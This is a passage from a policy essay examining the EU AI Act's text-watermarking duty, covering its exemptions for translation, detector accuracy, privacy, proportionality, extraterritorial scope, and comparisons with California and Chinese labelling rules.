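Read literally, the second exemption also excludes personal use, because it refers to input from "the deployer", and a person who translates a private letter is not a deployer. The Commission's examples don't make this distinction, and it would be unreasonable to exempt a company's translations but not an individual's.

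### One researcher, three uses

A biologist in Lisbon with a 6,000-word paper (about 8,000 tokens) might have a chatbot correct the grammar, translate the paper from Portuguese into English, or draft one 750-word section while she writes the rest herself. The chatbot watermarks everything it generates, and the detector works as in the earlier example, with two real choices in every five tokens and a false positive rate of 1%.

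| Use | Does the law require a mark? | What the watermark does | What a detector would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | No | Marks only the corrections | Usually nothing; about 2.5% of such papers test positive |
| Translating her paper | No, as the Commission reads the law | Marks the whole text | A hit practically every time |
| Drafting one section | Yes | Marks that section | A hit for about 46% of such papers, if tested whole |

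The first row assumes that the chatbot changes one token in 50. These corrections raise the paper's expected score by 32 points, but the detector's threshold is about 208 points above the average for unmarked text. A full translation raises the score by 1,600 points. Translation may leave the chatbot fewer real choices than free writing does, but even with a quarter as many choices, the detector would still catch about 98% of translated papers.

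The drafted section adds 200 points, which is just short of the threshold because 7,000 unmarked tokens dilute the signal. A detector run on the section alone finds the mark almost every time.

The detector therefore gives its strongest result for the translation, which needs no mark, and can easily miss the drafted section, which does. This happens even when the watermark works properly, because its signal depends on how many words the model chose. The law's exemption depends on whether the content changed, and a model can choose every word of a translation without changing the content.

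Bontcheva and colleagues allow signatories to report what proportion of a text their system generated and where the changes are. A result that pointed to one section would at least let the biologist explain what happened there, though it still could not show whether the system had translated that section or drafted it.

A researcher who uses a chatbot to draft a section of a paper has lighter duties than the chatbot's provider. She is a deployer because she uses it professionally, and the Commission counts scientific developments among matters of public interest, so the duty to label AI-generated text could apply to her. But she need not label the paper if it passes peer review and a journal takes editorial responsibility for it. The journal may have its own rules on disclosing AI use.

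If the biologist instead posts the translation on a public website without anyone checking it, she might have to label it, because the European Commission lists human-checked translations among the texts exempt from the labelling duty due to human review. She could then have to add a visible label even though the provider does not have to add a hidden mark.

### Marks that go beyond the law

The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude marks grammar fixes that the law exempts, while a publisher may print a wholly AI-written article without a label if a named person signs it off. The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because a few corrected commas rarely leave a detectable mark, and the publisher must also have somebody check the facts.

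Topfer (2026), in *The Invisible Co-signatory*, calls Anthropic's approach "over-compliance", a term he takes from the commentator Nesibe Kırış Can. In her view, the law set a threshold and Anthropic turned it into a default. The Code does not account for the over-compliance either, because the AI Act's exceptions also apply to its signatories.

The legal scholar Lilian Edwards replies that providers are still allowed to mark edits that are exempt from marking. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards 2026), she finds it reasonable, at Anthropic's scale, not to separate text that Claude wrote from text it helped with. She adds that the law would become nearly useless if providers could mark only text that was entirely AI-generated. That is true, but the critics could ask for something narrower, an unmarked mode for translation and proofreading alone.

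Such a mode would be easy to abuse. Someone could have a chatbot write an article in English, then paste it into a new conversation and ask for a German translation. The provider would see only a translation request and could not tell whether a human had written the text. The translation would then carry no mark, even though it is the kind of content the law is meant to mark.

A provider also takes a legal risk by relying on the exemption for translation, because it appears in the non-binding Guidelines but not by name in Article 50(2). A provider can be fined for marking too little but does not breach the Article by marking too much, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise marking everything.

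The result is still unfair in one respect, because the Guidelines let a tool that only translates leave its output unmarked, while the same sentences from Claude carry a mark. The biologist can avoid the mark by choosing the specialised tool, if she knows about the difference.

She could also try to remove the mark. Edwards finds nothing in the AI Act that stops a third party from making a removal tool, because the duties fall on providers. It is less clear whether Anthropic's terms allow her to remove the mark, since they forbid users to bypass its "systems or protective measures".

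### Suspicion of students, translators and non-native writers

In the Monash Lens article *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a philosopher compares a student essay that ChatGPT wrote from the assignment instructions with a scientist's findings that Claude put into fluent English. Both texts carry the same kind of mark, although the scientist did most of the intellectual work behind the second. The philosopher welcomes the transparency but fears that people will treat any watermark as a sign of wrongdoing.

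Part of this fear comes from older detectors that look for the style of AI writing. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* cites a 2023 Stanford study in which seven of these detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. The likely reason, according to Kevin Meyer's *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*, is that the tools looked for predictable words, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary.

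A watermark detector tests for a key, so it does not have this bias. But Meyer describes a remedy from the same study, in which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the essays in more sophisticated language and the old detectors then accepted them as human. With a watermark, this remedy would backfire, because the rewriting would put a mark on essays that had none.

Edwards sees false assumptions about the mark as a problem of social norms, not as Anthropic's fault, since the company has been open about the mark's limits. She advises anyone whose reputation could not survive a Claude watermark to avoid using Claude even for part of a text. That advice is fairly easy for a novelist to follow, but much harder for a scientist who needs help to publish in English, and whose translation the Commission considers exempt from marking.

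Universities and journals can do more about this than the EU can. A university that permits translation but forbids ghostwriting has to look at drafts, notes and the student's understanding of the subject, because a detector cannot distinguish one from the other.

### Authorship and the right to disclose

Topfer uses AI openly, but he objects that a provider now makes the disclosure for him and leaves out the context. He would tell readers which parts he wrote and how the AI helped, whereas a detector shows only that some AI was involved. To make the point, he had Claude draft the essay's last paragraph, which contains the sentence "The disclosure was mine to give". He also points out that the signal grows as a writer accepts more help, even if every suggestion serves the writer's own idea.

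The Jakarta Post (2026) goes further and describes people as "erased twice", first when a model trains on their past work without credit and again when a mark makes their present work seem "not quite theirs". The first complaint is about copyright and would remain without watermarks. The second depends on how readers interpret the mark.

As Anthropic points out, the mark takes away none of the author's legal rights. Topfer can still publish his own account, and a careful reader should trust it more than a detector's result because it contains more information. But voluntary disclosure works only for people who want to be honest, so a law against deception cannot rely on it alone. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, accepts that identifying AI content can build trust.

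### Privacy and the fear of tracing

A mark that identified the user would seriously threaten anonymous writers, including whistleblowers and political dissidents. WITNESS, the human rights group that commented on the draft Code, wanted stronger privacy rules for similar reasons.

The European Commission says that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it. Providers should not process information about the creator for marking, and EU data protection law applies in full. A separate key for each customer would be hard to reconcile with this.

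The reply is fairly convincing for text. When everyone's text is marked with the same key, a dissident's pamphlet carries the same kind of watermark as a recipe. Signed metadata on pictures needs more care, because the Code requires a time stamp if the system has a clock. A provider that kept detailed account records could in principle compare them with the time stamp and narrow down who made the picture.

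The detector also puts confidential manuscripts at risk, because an editor normally has to send a manuscript to the provider to test it. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to delete the content after the test, and encourage methods that send only a derivative of the text from which nobody can reconstruct the meaning. A publisher with a contractual duty of secrecy would be wise to wait for such a method.

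### Closed detectors

Tsai, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's announcement, objected that nobody outside the provider can verify a result. The problem is worse for an accused student if the university has access to the detector and the student does not. Researchers had anticipated this difficulty. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) names the governance of detection tools as one of four main barriers to watermarking.

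The Code restricts access to text detectors because they can give misleading results. That is a reason to keep a weak test from untrained users, but an accused person needs access to challenge a result that somebody else is already using.

The European Commission writes that a provider must make the means of detection available to people "potentially exposed to the content", which for a chatbot's text could be almost anyone. But the Commission has also approved a Code that lets signatories restrict the text detector to verified experts. This is hard to reconcile with the law. Article 50(2) limits the duty to what is feasible, and that may justify the restriction for a time, but it is harder to defend now that Mistral has opened its own detector to the public.

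An accused student has some means of defence. The Code requires signatories to let users download a signed result with a hash of the tested text. The student can ask the university for this file and check that the hash matches the submitted essay. If it doesn't, the university tested a different version. The AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, but that would be unlikely to settle a disciplinary case in time.

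### Freedom of expression

Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and pass on information without interference by public authorities. A hidden mark does not stop anyone from publishing, so any interference is indirect. For example, a writer might avoid a useful tool for fear of suspicion, or a platform might treat marked posts less favourably.

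Edwards has worried for some time that if most digital text carries provenance data, platforms may start to treat a mark, or even a missing one, as evidence that a post is fraudulent or untrue. She calls this "watermark censorship". She cites a 2026 British parliamentary briefing which found that no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark, but she expects platforms to do so eventually.

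The Guidelines address part of her concern. The European Commission says that a mark should not influence decisions about whether content is illegal, because a lawful text is lawful whether a person or an AI wrote it. But platforms can demote lawful posts under their own terms, and the Commission encourages the largest platforms to use marks when they assess risks such as disinformation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to take users' fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms. Affected writers can invoke this requirement, but it does not guarantee that their posts won't be demoted.

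The harm could become serious if platforms adopt automatic filters that demote marked posts, and it would fall heavily on people who need AI to write in another language. But it would be easier to forbid platforms to demote posts merely because of a mark than to abolish the marks.

### Cost for small firms

Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge in the Code that providers differ in size and capacity, and they call for simpler ways for small firms to comply. But Article 50(2) does not exempt small firms. The Commission also says that technical feasibility is objective and does not depend on a particular company's resources, so a five-person firm cannot argue that a standard watermark is infeasible merely because none of its staff know how to build one.

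A firm can cite cost, which the law lists as a separate consideration. The Code also accepts marks and detectors from a model's developer or another supplier, and lets a signatory rely on the supplier's tests and documents. For open-source tools, the firm need only document what is not already public. The remaining work could still take a small team several days, and the team has to repeat some of the tests regularly.

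The risk of a fine is also smaller. For a firm with a turnover of 2 million euros, the maximum is 60,000 euros, because the lower of the two limits applies. A fine of that size could still hurt the firm badly, but the European Commission tells authorities to consider a small company's economic viability.

Cost is a weak objection to the duty when a firm can use a good supplier, but a stronger one when the firm runs its own model. The case for lighter treatment is strongest for narrow products that pose little risk of deception.

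### Too much marking, or too little for readers?

Other critics think the duty does too little. IP STARS, commenting on the draft Guidelines, doubted that many people would put a text into a detection tool. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that Claude's text has no visible label and that Anthropic's mark does not satisfy a publisher's own duty to label.

The European Commission had to interpret the law rather freely to reconcile it with hidden marks. Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people at the latest on "first exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes this to mean the moment when somebody opens a detector to check the content, although most people would say they were first exposed to an article when they read it.

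A visible label on everything a chatbot writes would answer this criticism, but it would make the other objections much stronger. Every translated letter would carry a label showing its recipient that AI was used. Readers would also see so many labels that they might soon ignore them. Edwards doubts that even the existing labels will achieve much, and compares them with the "hopeless history" of compulsory labels on spam, which only honest senders used.

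As a compromise, the AI Act requires hidden marks on much AI-generated content but visible labels on little of it. This works only if platforms and newsrooms check the marks for their readers. The Code encourages signatories to make detectors available inside platforms, but does not require it. Making detectors available in more platforms would help readers more than extending the marking duty to more kinds of text.

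### Is the duty proportionate?

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary (meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well), and not excessive in relation to its benefits. Article 52(1) of the Charter applies a similar test to limits on fundamental rights. UNU cites legal commentary that finds "a principle of technological proportionality" in the feasibility clause of Article 50(2). But that clause limits how good a mark must be and has little effect on how much writing needs one.

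The Court of Justice usually gives EU lawmakers wide discretion. In *Fedesa*, a 1990 case about hormones in livestock farming, it held that it would strike down a measure of that kind only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The Court is stricter when a law seriously interferes with fundamental rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a law that made telecoms companies store data about nearly everyone's communications, partly because the law covered people with no link to serious crime.

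An opponent of Article 50(2) could cite the second case, since the marking duty also covers people whom nobody suspects of anything. But the telecoms data showed whom each person had contacted, when and from where. A text watermark without personal information is much less intrusive, so a court would probably allow lawmakers more discretion.

A measure need not solve the whole problem to be suitable. Marks help identify unedited AI-generated text, and signed metadata helps identify AI-generated pictures, so the duty contributes to its aim. For text, the contribution is modest while few people have access to a detector.

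Most milder measures would work less well than the marking duty. Relying on users to label AI text would miss dishonest users, as would letting each writer turn the watermark off. A log of all outputs would be worse for privacy. Style-based detectors, such as Pangram, are the most serious alternative because they impose nothing on writers or providers, but the Code's drafters did not consider such methods mature enough in June 2026.

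Marking places almost no burden on most private notes, because nobody will test them. The burden is much heavier for a translator or a student whose career depends on how someone else interprets a detector's result. The law could do more to reduce this burden. It exempts translation but does not discourage providers from marking it, and it gives a person under suspicion no right to a test.

On this analysis, the duty would very probably pass a proportionality test for pictures, audio and video, and more likely than not for text. The Commission's approval of the Code in July 2026 does not settle the question, because the Commission assessed whether the Code covers the marking and labelling duties, not whether those duties are proportionate. The case for marking text would be stronger if an accused writer could get an independent test and if detectors reported which passages carried the mark.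 The EU could make both changes without reducing how much text providers must mark.

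## Does the EU rule reach people outside Europe?

The AI Act binds companies anywhere that offer AI systems in the EU. It can also bind a company that has never done business there if somebody uses its system's output in the EU. It is less clear whether these companies must mark text their systems generate for people outside the EU. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, while OpenAI marks text from its apps only for users in the EU, and no court has ruled on either approach.

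### Two ways into the AI Act

Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies the AI Act to providers anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. This part is settled. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, but they offer ChatGPT and Claude to Europeans, so they must comply with Article 50(2).

Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", so a company with no European customers could fall under this rule.

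Lawmakers wanted to stop businesses from evading the Act by sending data abroad for AI processing and getting the results back, but the Act's wording covers much more. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of a single item of AI content made in the US, India or China. If somebody else shares it on social media in the EU, that could be enough to bring the original provider under the Act.

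Recital 22 is narrower than the article because it refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) called the difference in wording slight but material. Legal researcher Benedikt Bartylla explains in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the European Parliament originally put intent in the binding text, but it ended up in a recital after negotiations with the other institutions.

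Bartylla doubts that intent would limit the rule much. Providers generally don't care where their output goes, so the user's intent would have to count, and users nearly always know when they are using something in the EU. For many AI systems, he would borrow the territorial limits of other EU laws, such as data protection law. The systems covered by Article 50 have no corresponding law to borrow from, so he would ask where the affected person is. For a marked text, that person is presumably the reader. He accepts that EU law would then apply very broadly.

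The European Commission takes a milder view in the Guidelines, which say that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not be enough on its own to bring a foreign provider under the duty. Mishcon de Reya notes that this is subject to the market surveillance authority's assessment. Slaughter and May ask what a provider must do to benefit from this, since other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough. Bartylla would excuse a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep its output out of the EU, for example by displaying warnings. He argues that it would be disproportionate to hold such a provider liable for what somebody else did.

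### An article from Texas, published in Paris

Suppose a freelance writer in Austin has a chatbot draft an article about water prices, and a magazine in Paris publishes it.

If the chatbot is available only in the US, the answer depends on how the article got to Paris. If the magazine found it on her blog and reprinted it, the use in the EU was incidental and the provider probably had no duty to mark it. If the magazine commissioned the article, she intended it for Paris, so the wording of Article 2 covers the provider. The provider can reply that it could not have foreseen this.

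If she used ChatGPT or Claude, the provider is bound by the Act because it offers the chatbot in the EU. The dispute is about which outputs the provider must mark. Article 50(2) refers to "the outputs of the AI system" without specifying a place. On a broad reading, a provider that offers a chatbot in the EU must mark everything the chatbot writes anywhere, including a long letter from one Texan to another.

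The narrow reading relies on EU product law, which usually applies to the individual items sold in the EU. A toaster made for Texas need not meet European standards, even if the same factory supplies France. Bartylla points out that Article 2(1)(a) follows this tradition. On this reading, the service that Texans use isn't the one on the EU market. This seems the better reading for the letter, which cannot deceive anyone in Europe. But the article did reach Europe, so Article 2(1)(c) might still apply to it.

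The provider must also decide whether to mark the article long before it can know that the magazine will print it.

| Who used the chatbot, and what happened to the text | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| A person in Paris used a chatbot offered in the EU | Yes |
| A Texan used a US-only chatbot, and a Paris magazine reprinted the text unasked | Probably not |
| A Texan used a US-only chatbot to write for a Paris magazine | Disputed |
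| A Texan used ChatGPT or Claude, and the text was published in Paris | Disputed |
| A Texan used ChatGPT or Claude, and the text never left Texas | Probably not, but the wording of Article 50(2) leaves room for doubt |

Much depends on what "unforeseeable" means. OpenAI cannot foresee that this particular article will appear in Paris, but it can foresee that Europeans will read some of what Americans write with ChatGPT. Marking by region is probably enough if the test applies to each text separately. If the test is whether a provider can foresee some of its output reaching Europe, almost any large provider would have to mark everything.

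The writer may also have to label the article herself, unless the magazine reviews it and takes editorial responsibility.

The Commission is stricter about deepfakes. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that posting one on the open internet may trigger the labelling duty even if it isn't aimed at the EU. According to Mishcon de Reya, a foreign deployer has no such duty if the content reaches Europeans through unforeseeable channels outside its control. Expecting more foresight from deployers than from providers is reasonable, since a deployer decides where to publish.

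### Does the law compel worldwide marking?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A Texan using the chat app | Marked | Not marked |
| A Parisian using the chat app | Marked | Marked |
| A Texan company using the API | Marked | Marked only if the company switches it on |
| Reason given | No "durable way to scope it by region" | "Room to learn" before any wider use |

Anthropic gives a technical reason, not a legal one, for marking AI-generated content worldwide. It says it is doing so "at launch" and will keep evaluating other approaches, which would make little sense if it believed the law required worldwide marking. Headlines such as Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) suggest, by contrast, that the company had no choice.

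The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why Anthropic couldn't limit the watermark to EU users. A reader gave a legal reason, arguing that Anthropic offers Claude in the EU and cannot know where each text Claude writes will end up, so the only reliable way to comply is to mark everything.

Marking everything is the safest way to comply, but that doesn't mean the law requires it. For that, a provider would have to be responsible for every text that eventually reaches Europe, and the Guidelines reject that view, at least for incidental and unforeseeable use.

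Raschka replied by comparing this to a drug company, which may sell a medicine to American patients even though somebody could export it to the EU, where it has not been approved. If that happens, he thought, the exporter should be liable instead of the manufacturer.

This objection to the broad reading is fair, but the comparison with a drug company makes it look slightly stronger than it is. Customs officers can stop a box of pills and read the packet, but an editor in Paris who receives an unmarked text from Austin cannot tell that a mark is missing, and the writer who sent it cannot add OpenAI's watermark afterwards. The duty is also much lighter than a ban, since the American user still gets the text.

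UNU calls worldwide marking "a choice, not a legal obligation" and suspects that one version of Claude was cheaper to run than two. Slaughter and May similarly say of AI models in general that serving a different one in each region often takes too much computing power. That is a weaker explanation for worldwide text watermarks, because the same model can add a watermark for users in Paris and leave it out for users in Texas.

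OpenAI's approach shows that regional marking is possible in an app, but not that it is lawful.

Each approach has a drawback. Suppose, with invented figures, that Americans generate 1,000 long texts and Europeans read 20 of them. Worldwide marking puts a watermark in 980 texts that nobody in Europe will see. Regional marking leaves all 20 unmarked, and those might include articles that a propaganda group in Texas generated for French voters. The 20 are the greater concern for a law against deception, but the people who generated the other 980 can reasonably ask why their texts need a mark.

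The law seems to put pressure on companies to mark AI-generated content worldwide without clearly requiring it. A provider that marks everything runs no legal risk in Europe, while one that varies its marking by region has to rely on a phrase in non-binding Guidelines.

### Rules from a parliament they did not elect

The text a Texan gets from Claude now carries a watermark because of the EU's AI Act, though she cannot vote for the European Parliament or for any of the governments that agreed to the Act. One of the Claude subscribers who complained in August made roughly this point.

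Published American criticism has mostly focused on other issues. In *It's getting harder to prove you're human*, Centers (2026) attacks the marks as part of a growing mass of "regulations, rules, and requirements". In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that a measure meant for deepfakes has become a stigma.

US officials have attacked European technology rules more broadly. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He was talking about EU rules on online platforms and data protection, and the marking duty did not begin to apply until a year and a half later, but the same complaint could be made about it.

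The usual reply is that companies have to follow a market's rules to sell there. An American carmaker that wants to sell in France has to meet EU safety rules. If it builds all its cars to the same design, drivers in Texas get European features because the company chose to do that, and they can complain to the company or buy another car. By the same logic, Anthropic could leave the EU or find a way to limit its watermark, and a Texan who dislikes the watermark can use ChatGPT.

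Legal scholars call this pattern the "Brussels effect", in which a company follows an EU rule everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. According to Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term, one condition for the effect is that the company cannot easily split its product by market. OpenAI evidently can split its apps by market, so the effect may be weaker for text watermarks than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

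The reply about market access is convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not for a developer in Austin who has never offered anything to Europeans and comes under the Act only because a customer's text was used in Paris. He never sought access to the EU market, so he never accepted its conditions.

The EU would have to justify Article 2(1)(c) by the effect of AI output on people in Europe. American law sometimes relies on the same idea. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, a US appeals court held that American antitrust law could apply to agreements made abroad if the parties intended to affect imports into the US and did affect them. That rule was easier to defend than Article 2(1)(c) because it required intent, which the EU law mentions only in a recital.

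An American developer with no staff, customers or assets in the EU faces little practical risk, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. Europeans may be affected more. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the uncertainty to delay some features or whole products in Europe, though the people affected by those delays would at least be able to vote on the rules.

### California's law and China's measures

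California has its own marking law, which also reaches beyond the state's borders. The California AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but a later bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, moved the date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. At first the law covered only generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users.

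SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 and effective immediately, removed that threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the duties now apply to anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. A small French developer with a public image generator therefore has to follow California's rules, although it has no vote there either.

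California requires a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the law's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. However, the law's duties do not cover the text itself. The law originally also required providers to offer users the option of a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement.

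China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, issued by the internet regulator and three other authorities, cover text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must put a hidden mark in the metadata of generated files. They must also add a label that people can see or hear where the content might mislead the public. This includes text from chatbots, where the label can be a notice in or around the text.

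A provider in China may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but it must tell the user about the duty to label and must keep a record for at least six months. Such a record would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that marking should not involve information about the creator.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies since | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026; revised 30 September 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
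| Images, video, audio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Required; under the Code, also in plain text of 200 tokens or more | Required | Required in file metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible label | Required of deployers for deepfakes and some published text | Not required of providers | Required of providers where content might mislead |
| Online platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Large ones must show users the origin data from January 2027 | Must check for marks and label posts |

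### Is it unusual to include text?

China's rule covered text eleven months before the EU's did, but the EU's is unusual in putting a hidden mark in the words themselves. China's compulsory hidden mark is in the file, so a paragraph copied from a chat window loses it, and Chinese readers have to rely on the visible label. California requires no marking for text, and the UK has no equivalent marking duty, according to Faegre Drinker.

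Any watermark that a Texan finds in Claude's text is therefore probably there because of the EU's AI Act. But a provider would have reason to mark pictures even without the Act, because several governments want them marked.

California has also influenced the EU's Code. In a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the three academics who chaired the Code's working group on marking credit the Californian law with an "instrumental role" in their own rules. Becker wrote SB 1000 and has an interest in publicising this praise, but it came from the people who drafted the European text.

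California also requires more information in a picture's hidden mark than the EU does. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The Code only encourages providers to name the company and the model. A provider that wants a single format for both markets would have to use the Californian one, so its European users would get pictures marked to California's standard.
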